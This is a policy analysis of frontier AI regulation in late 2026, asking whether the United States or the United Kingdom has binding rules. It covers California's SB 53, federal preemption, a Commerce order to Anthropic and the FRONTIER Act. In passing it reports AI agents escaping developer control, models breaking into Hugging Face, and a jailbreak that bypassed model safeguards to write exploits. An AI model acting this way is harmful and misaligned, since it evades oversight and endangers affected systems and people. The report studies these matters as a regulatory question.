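SB 53 also requires more than publishing a policy. It defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a page stating that the company has no protocols would not comply. The Attorney General could argue that the vague framework for Model A also fails, because it does not describe how the company sets capability thresholds or applies safeguards. This argument would probably work against a very thin framework, but much less well against a long, carefully qualified one.

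Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also decide how much risk is acceptable. But the Commission can conclude that a company's tests or safeguards were inadequate under the AI Act even if the company kept every promise, whereas California's Attorney General has to show that the company broke its framework, misled people or failed to publish or report something.

These weaknesses limit how much SB 53 can do for safety, but compliance is still mandatory. As of 4 December 2026, the law met the main rule's tests of legal force, target, content and timing, and failed only because it was the law of one state.

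## Can state laws count for the United States?

The main rule requires a law to apply throughout the country, which leaves the count at three. If one state's law is enough, California's SB 53 makes the United States the fourth G7 country with binding frontier AI regulation. SB 53 is the only state law that could change the count, because New York's and Illinois's laws take effect a day after the deadline and Connecticut's imposes no safety duties on developers.

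### How far California's law reaches

SB 53 is a California law, and it covers most of the companies whose frontier models people worry about. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Google and Meta are also headquartered in California, though Microsoft and Amazon are headquartered in Washington state. An August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) put AI-related venture capital in California in 2026 at $366 billion, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

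California's law would still apply to a developer that moved its head office out of the state but kept doing business there. New York takes the same approach. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, OpenAI and Anthropic must both register there by 1 January 2027, although neither is a New York company.

Developers also have little reason to train a separate model for each state. If the California company tests Model A for biological risks because it promised to in its SB 53 framework, a customer in Ohio gets a tested model too.

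It is less certain that developers use one compliance framework for the whole country. A single framework would probably be cheapest, but that doesn't show that companies use one, and industry complaints seem to suggest that they don't. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned on 1 December about the burden of differing state requirements. However, his examples were age-verification laws and inconsistent definitions of AI products, which are weak evidence about frontier safety, where the state laws are unusually similar.

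States can also sue frontier developers. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court ordered OpenAI to isolate its models better, the order would affect models that people use in all fifty states.

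But the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Those statutes are general laws, so they fail the target test. The case is good evidence that a state has power over a developer, but weaker evidence that this power comes from frontier legislation.

### When a state law becomes a country's law

People sometimes say the United States has a rule when only its states have made one. For example, all fifty states require companies to tell people about certain breaches of their personal data, so it is fair to say American companies have this duty, even though Congress has never passed a general law requiring it. State laws could therefore satisfy the main rule if enough states had them.

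State frontier AI laws are far from covering enough of the country to count for the United States. On 4 December 2026, California was the only state where developers already had to report safety incidents or follow a safety framework, and about one American in nine lives there. If only Bavaria had such a law, few people would say that Germany had one. More states may legislate in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Democrats gained six governorships in November and suggests that states may move faster than Congress. None of this will change the law in most states by the end of December.

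The argument from reach also implies that a law can count for countries that did not pass it. If binding the leading developers were enough, the EU AI Act would already give the United States frontier regulation, and SB 53 would give it to Canada and Japan, where people use the same models. Supporters of counting SB 53 can fairly answer that an American legislature passed it, but their argument then depends on who made the law, and California's legislature represents only one state.

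A state law with wide reach can still leave gaps that a national law would not. For example, California would find it very hard to enforce SB 53 against a Texas company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, uses it only in-house and does no business in California. This gap is small for now because today's leading developers all want Californian customers.

France counts because it is part of the EU and the AI Act applies throughout the country, even though the French parliament did not write it. SB 53 does not make the United States count in the same way because, although an American legislature wrote it, it does not cover the other 49 states. The European equivalent of SB 53 would be a frontier law that France had passed alone, which would not give the EU as a whole, or Italy, frontier regulation.

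State law therefore does not make the United States count under the main rule. Most of the leading American developers do have binding safety duties at home because of California's law, which is important, but this report's question is about countries. If any legislature's law counted, the United States would count from 1 January 2026, when SB 53's duties began.

### Why an executive order cannot annul a state law

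Even on the loose reading, SB 53 counts only if it is still in force on 31 December. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws, and could do so through Congress, federal agencies or the courts.

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute, or a court can find that a state law interferes with a federal one. A federal agency can also override state law through its rules, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

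Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November.

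The proposals have since become milder. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June that would have displaced state laws for three years instead of ten. The version of the FRONTIER Act that one of its sponsors outlined in November would preserve stronger state laws.

On 11 December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until one exists, for action against "onerous" state laws. The order instructs federal officials, who must act "consistent with applicable law", and no section declares a state law void. Neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president a general power to cancel state statutes.

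| Instruction in the order | How it could affect a state law | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The Attorney General sets up a task force to sue states | A court suspends the law or strikes it down | A judge has to agree |
| The Commerce Department identifies onerous laws and makes those states ineligible for some broadband money | The state repeals or weakens the law to keep the money | The state has to give in |
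| Agencies consider attaching similar conditions to other grants | The state agrees not to enforce the law during the grant | The state has to sign |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a disclosure standard for AI models | The standard displaces conflicting state laws | The Commission has to adopt it and have the authority to do so |
| The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law overrides state AI laws | Companies cite the explanation in court | A court has to accept it |
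| The president's advisers draft a bill | Congress preempts state laws | Both chambers have to pass it |

The last instruction would be unnecessary if the order itself could eliminate state laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also wrote days after the signing that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws, in an article quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

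A federal disclosure standard would be the most direct threat to SB 53, which is largely a disclosure law. But the Federal Communications Commission regulates telephones, broadcasting and similar services, and would have to persuade a court that Congress had also given it power over AI models. If California accepted grant conditions that barred it from enforcing SB 53, the statute would remain law, but developers could ignore it for the length of the grant.

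### What the pressure has achieved

The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January 2026. In November it moved the task force's work into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates the department's own civil lawsuits about advanced AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law in a case over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Act concerned discrimination by "high-risk" systems used in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare, so it was never a frontier law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the Act from taking effect on 30 June, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge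 to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) explains xAI's argument that an AI model is a form of protected expression.

The Justice Department challenged Colorado's Act on equal protection grounds and did not argue that the executive order overrode it. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarises the department's claim that the Act compelled developers to discriminate by race and sex to avoid unequal results, and allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. This argument would not work against SB 53, which does not regulate how a model treats different groups.

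Colorado replaced its AI Act before any judge ruled on these claims. Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act for the time being, and that the judge approved the agreement within hours. On 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that it dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, because Colorado politicians had been arguing about the Act since 2024. Still, a state whose politicians already doubt a law may weaken it to avoid a long court case.

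The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on the policy statement that the order required. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC argues that a company does so if it secretly distorts its model's truthful answers, even when a state law requires the distortion. In the FTC's view, such a state law conflicts with federal law and is therefore "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

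The theory's middle step is weak, because a company that openly explains what a state law requires of it is hardly deceiving anyone. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC had not shown how obeying such a law would be deceptive, and that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that the statement is not a rule and creates no new obligations by itself. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even if the FTC adopted it and a court accepted it, SB 53 would probably survive, since publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident does not change a model's outputs.

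The administration had more success in Utah, where frontier AI legislation had not yet passed. HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, had the same thresholds as SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. But on 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia, who says he withdrew it, plans to bring it back in 2027, when he will be a state senator.

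The letter had no legal force, but it could work because Utah's legislature is Republican and has reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican president. The Democratic governors of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all signed frontier bills, California's shortly before the order and the others after it. So far, federal pressure has done more to stop frontier laws from spreading than to undo existing ones, which helps explain why so few states have one.

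### Could a court block SB 53 by 31 December?

No court was known to have blocked a state frontier law by 4 December 2026. But courts can stop other AI laws fairly quickly. xAI sued Minnesota three days before the state's ban on AI-generated fake nude images took effect on 1 August. In September a district judge refused to suspend the ban, but The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that a federal appeals court suspended it on 2 October. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons.

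That took 65 days. At that pace, a suit against SB 53 filed on 4 December would succeed around 7 February 2027.

A judge can act faster by granting a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days. If a judge granted one against SB 53 on 18 December, it could still be in effect on 31 December. But the company asking for it would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause it harm that a later judgment could not repair. SB 53 has been in force since January, so the judge would ask why the harm had become urgent only in December. The Minnesota district judge thought xAI had waited too long even though it sued before the ban began.

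A challenger's best argument would probably be that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that a similar objection would probably succeed against a state law making social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 requires less political disclosures, about what a company does to make its own product safe, and courts usually give states more room to require facts of that kind. A district court has also refused to block another California law, which makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win for xAI would encourage a suit against SB 53 but would not suspend SB 53 itself.

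The executive order suggests a second argument, that states may not regulate commerce beyond their borders. The more fully California governs AI development for the whole country, the stronger the case for counting SB 53, but the easier it is to argue that the state has overstepped. That argument has looked weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised almost all of the animals.

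The quickest way to suspend SB 53 would be for California to agree to stop enforcing it, as Colorado did with its own law. California's Attorney General, who sued OpenAI less than three weeks before 4 December, seems very unlikely to offer that. The chance that SB 53 will be under suspension on 31 December is probably around 1%.

New York's RAISE Act may be easier to challenge in time, because its duties do not begin until 1 January and a company could hardly be accused of waiting too long to sue. The trade group NetChoice sued on 13 November to stop another New York law that starts the same day, on warning labels for social media. But a December injunction against the RAISE Act would not affect the count on any reading that requires duties to be in force, because the Act's duties would not have begun by the end of 2026 anyway.

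## Has the US federal government made binding rules for frontier models?

As of 4 December 2026, no federal law required frontier developers in general to test their models for severe risks or to report safety incidents. The government came closest in June, when it ordered Anthropic alone not to let foreigners use its two most capable models without a licence. That order lasted 18 days. Members of Congress had proposed several bills that would impose lasting duties, but Congress had passed none.

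### Promises and voluntary testing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI with six chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP reports that the accord is voluntary, though it "opened the door to future regulation". It also reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

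The accord is therefore not legally binding. It also does not apply to Amazon and Microsoft, which AP does not list as signatories.

Federal testing is also voluntary, both under CAISI's agreements with developers and under the framework for reviewing frontier models that Trump told agencies to design in his order of 2 June. The administration seems to have had a framework by September but kept it confidential. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies urged the president to publish it. A general rule could not be kept confidential, because companies would need to know its terms to obey them.

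Voluntary review can still delay a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a developer that showed its new models to the government in June and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. The company called this a "short-term step". It had no legal duty to agree, but it announced the limited release two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown that it could act against a company without the company's consent.

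### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's US offices. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Mythos was for selected users, while Fable had more safeguards and was for everyone else.

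According to Mayer Brown, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. A user who did this could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic was legally required to comply with the letter, whereas it could refuse requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted such requests. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the letter, saying that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

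Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce uses these "is informed" letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It describes a letter covering every foreigner in the world as unprecedented.

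It is doubtful that the law allowed this. When someone in Toronto types a question and a model in California answers, the model stays in California, so Anthropic may not have exported anything. Commerce had taken roughly this view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

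A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The restrictions ended before the courts could settle the matter. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Bove puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored access the next day. It also made another voluntary commitment, to give federal authorities its future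 frontier models to test before release.

### Is one order to one company regulation?

The best argument for counting the order is that it did what people want frontier regulation to do. The government decided that a model's capabilities made it dangerous and required the developer to restrict it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

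But a regulation sets out in advance what companies must do. If another developer's Model A could find and exploit the same software flaws as Fable, that developer could still have sold it on 13 June to anyone abroad whom the existing export rules allowed, because the letter applied only to Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review notes that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, but even then Model A's developer would not have known how capable a model had to be before it needed a licence.

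The order also fails the timing test because it ended six months before 31 December. Commerce might send a letter to another company in December, but that would still instruct only one developer. Commerce's claim that it can send such letters does not create a duty for companies that have not received one.

It is harder to say whether a published export control on every model above some technical threshold would count. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could create one by adding an item to its export control list. The control would apply to all developers, but they could comply without testing anything, by serving only Americans. The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended export controls to the weights of some models. The Trump administration's policy is not to enforce that rule, so it isn't a working federal rule either.

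### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most developed proposal for general federal duties is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. His main partner on the bill is Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

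The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of more than 10^26 FLOP. It divides developers into tiers by revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
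| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The spending test would cover some companies that are exempt from SB 53's heavier duties. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in development costs over three years would be "large" under the federal bill, but its revenue is far below California's threshold of $500 million a year. A laboratory with no sales would still be exempt from the heavier duties.

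The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If the Paris company gave Model B the abilities of Model A while staying at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the law would still not cover Model B until Congress amended it. The European Commission could designate the same model as posing systemic risk.

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as under California's SB 53. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment. This would make it harder for developers to comply by making vague promises, which SB 53 allows.

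The bill would require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to determine whether it had followed its own framework, much as Illinois will require from 2028. A very large developer would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The organisation would report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months. A very large developer that promised only weak tests and carried them out could pass the audit but fail the assessment.

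Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $500 billion of benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would not accept those odds, especially those who would bear the risk and receive little of the benefit. The Under Secretary might be able to make the standard stricter through the licensing rules, but the definition itself is lenient towards any model expected to be very useful.

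The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control over a model would both count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. Unlike in California, the developer of Model A would therefore have to report any theft of the model's weights. The harmless break-in at the hospital supplier would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that phrase.

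The maximum penalty for breaking these rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

### What would happen to the state laws?

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

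California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they have applied since January 2026. The sponsors' summary and the ban on enforcing state laws as well as adopting them are evidence against this reading, but a court would have to decide.

Some state powers would survive. States could still use general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI. Whistleblower protections are not among the three areas. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act after opting in to receive reports.

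A larger problem is that Section 9 would take effect on signature, because the bill has no general commencement date, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, California might lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework rules that day, but the federal replacement would not begin until 20 December 2027. For that year, the developer of Model A might have no enforceable duty to follow any safety framework.

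The United States would nevertheless seem to meet the main rule at once. The 72-hour reports have to wait for Commerce to build a reporting system, but the 24-hour duty to tell law enforcement about life-threatening incidents does not, so it would apply nationwide from the day of signature.

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Roll Call reported that the draft's three-year preemption would have covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would also have overridden laws outside frontier safety, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its preemption clause, Section 9, has no expiry date and would last until Congress repealed it.

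Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The sponsors want a single standard so that companies don't have to follow a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is a fairly weak reason to ban stronger state laws for frontier developers, because the existing state laws are so similar. It would be a better reason if ten more states passed laws with conflicting tests.

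In November, Trahan moved towards the critics' position. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, an approach known as floor preemption. The federal 72-hour deadline would then replace California's 15 days, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

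Floor preemption is hard to apply when a state law is weaker than the federal one in some respects and stronger in others. SB 53, for example, has lower penalties than the July bill but protects whistleblowers, which the bill does not. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole statutes or individual duties. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

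### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The rival proposals differ most on this point. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a disaster on the scale that SB 53 covers. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, which the Secretary could renew only after a new finding.

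Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the bill, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The table compares both with two of the proposals in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A dash marks a point that Crowell & Moring's summary leaves open.

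| Proposal | Who is covered | Who may stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, House) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | Commerce Secretary; a court can review a final order | Bars state duties in three areas; Trahan's revision would keep stronger ones |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some state laws in the same three areas |
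| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Senate; Casar, House) | Developers of advanced AI | The act itself would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, House) | "Covered entities", which must keep the ability to shut their systems down | Homeland Security Secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | — |

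Other Senate proposals focus on testing, reporting and liability. Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a process, led by the standards agency NIST, to test and verify models. Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers promptly report incidents such as loss of control over autonomous agents. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy want to let people who are hacked by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bipartisan proposal in November, but they would still have to introduce it as a bill.

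Bernie Sanders's bill goes furthest, but its effect depends largely on how it defines superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The models that broke into Hugging Face might already qualify if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a model had to meet all of them, the ban would probably affect few or no models at first.

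Letting the Secretary act before a court does would save time, and a model spreading through hospital networks could do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepared their filings. In such a case, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary skip advance notice, and a court generally could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a developer's model offline for up to 45 days. Anthropic knows that danger especially well, which helps explain why it wants a judge involved and is also a reason to treat its draft with some caution. Its proposal need not be slow, because judges can hear emergency requests within hours, but few judges could quickly assess a disputed claim about what a model can do.

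Both bills try to prevent a repeat of the June order. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But in its letter to Anthropic, Commerce relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future Secretary could give that reason again and argue that the emergency procedure did not apply. As Baker Botts describes it, Anthropic's draft seems tighter because it would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

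### Could any of this become law by 31 December?

H.R. 9925 was still at an early stage in Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and a copy from September lists no later action. The bill had 11 cosponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring. Clearing committee would not have been enough to make the bill law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

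The House committees would normally hold a hearing and vote on amendments before sending the bill to the full House. House leaders can skip most of this and call a quick vote, but the bill then needs a two-thirds majority. In the Senate, ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 votes and usually several days. On 9 November, for example, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on energy and data centres, which still had to go through amendments and a final vote. Both chambers must also agree on the same text, and AP reported on 4 December that there was no consensus on what a final AI law should contain or whether it should override state law.

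The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning it. Trump could therefore leave a bill that reached him after 19 December pending at the end of the year. He could sign sooner, but AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry.

The annual defence bill is the best vehicle for a late addition, because Congress passes one every year. The AI proposals for the bill that Lau and colleagues describe are about chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. House leaders from both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. Crowell & Moring also expected that Congress might restrict chip exports before the session ends.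 Neither source mentions a proposal to add safety duties for model developers.

Chip controls affect who can train a frontier model, but they place duties on the companies that sell chips or rent out computing power. An American developer could obey them without assessing the risks of its own models, so a defence bill with only these provisions would not make the United States count toward the four.

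An executive order would be faster, since the president could sign one on 30 December without a vote. AP's account of the political situation on 4 December mentions no pending order on frontier models, and in June Trump chose voluntary review over mandatory testing. A serious incident could change his mind, as the discovery of the jailbreak apparently changed the administration's approach to Anthropic within days of the June order. But he would still need statutory authority over private developers, and the order would have to apply to more than one of them.

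A federal frontier AI statute by 31 December looks well under 1% likely. An executive order or a general Commerce Department rule that met the question's main criterion is somewhat more likely, perhaps 1%, because fewer people would have to agree to it.

### What the new majorities can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, three days after the deadline, and Republicans control both chambers until then. Bills not passed by then expire, so Trahan would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act under a new number.

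The result may make a December deal less likely. Republicans have a reason to settle before they lose control, but Democrats can expect better terms in January, especially on state law. Trahan's willingness to proceed without Obernolte suggests she has more confidence in the next Congress than in this one.

From January, Democrats will chair the committees, decide which bills get votes and be able to pass a bill through the House without Republican help. They can also subpoena documents and testimony, so OpenAI, for example, might have to give a committee its internal records on the Hugging Face attack. A subpoena is binding, but it requires a company to answer particular questions about what it has done and does not impose a continuing duty to manage risk.

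In the Senate, 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a frontier bill. That looks possible, since some Republicans already support AI safety bills. Overriding a Republican president's veto would be much harder. If every member voted, it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

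Democrats therefore need Trump to agree to their bills, or at least to be reluctant to veto them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the legislative framework that the White House (2026) published in March. AP lists some of the framework's priorities, including protecting children, limiting electricity costs and preventing censorship, but none is specifically about catastrophic risk. A compromise might combine some of these priorities with incident reporting for frontier developers, although the parties would still have to settle their disagreement over state laws.

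Democrats could also attach binding rules for frontier models to legislation that Trump wants, such as the next annual defence bill. He would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill.

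## How close is the United Kingdom to a frontier AI law?

As of 4 December 2026, no British statute required frontier developers to assess severe risks from their models or report safety incidents, and the government had not introduced a bill that would. Parliament was close to passing a cybersecurity bill that included a clause on AI agents but mainly covered essential services such as hospitals and power companies. A committee of MPs had called for a separate AI safety bill in the next session of Parliament, which will probably not begin before spring 2027.

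### Testing by consent

The British government deals with frontier developers mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 to test models for dangerous capabilities, preferably before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that AISI is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation.

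If the California company refused to share Model A, no statute would let AISI demand it. AISI could still test the model after release, but only as an ordinary customer, with all the safeguards on. AISI couldn't make the company disclose an incident either. And if it concluded that Model A could help a novice make a pathogen and the company disagreed, the company could release the model anyway.

Developers have withheld access before. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that another committee of MPs later found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused access.

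In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing some frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the new evaluations followed work with both the developers and the US government. AISI had therefore needed the US government's consent as well as the developers'.

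A British statute would only partly solve this problem, because Parliament can set conditions for selling to British customers but can't order American officials to allow a test. If Britain required developers to give AISI access before selling a model there, and the American government forbade the developer of Model A to do so, the company could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market.

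### The bill that Labour promised

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans, the government said more cautiously that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. A law like that might well have met this question's main rule.

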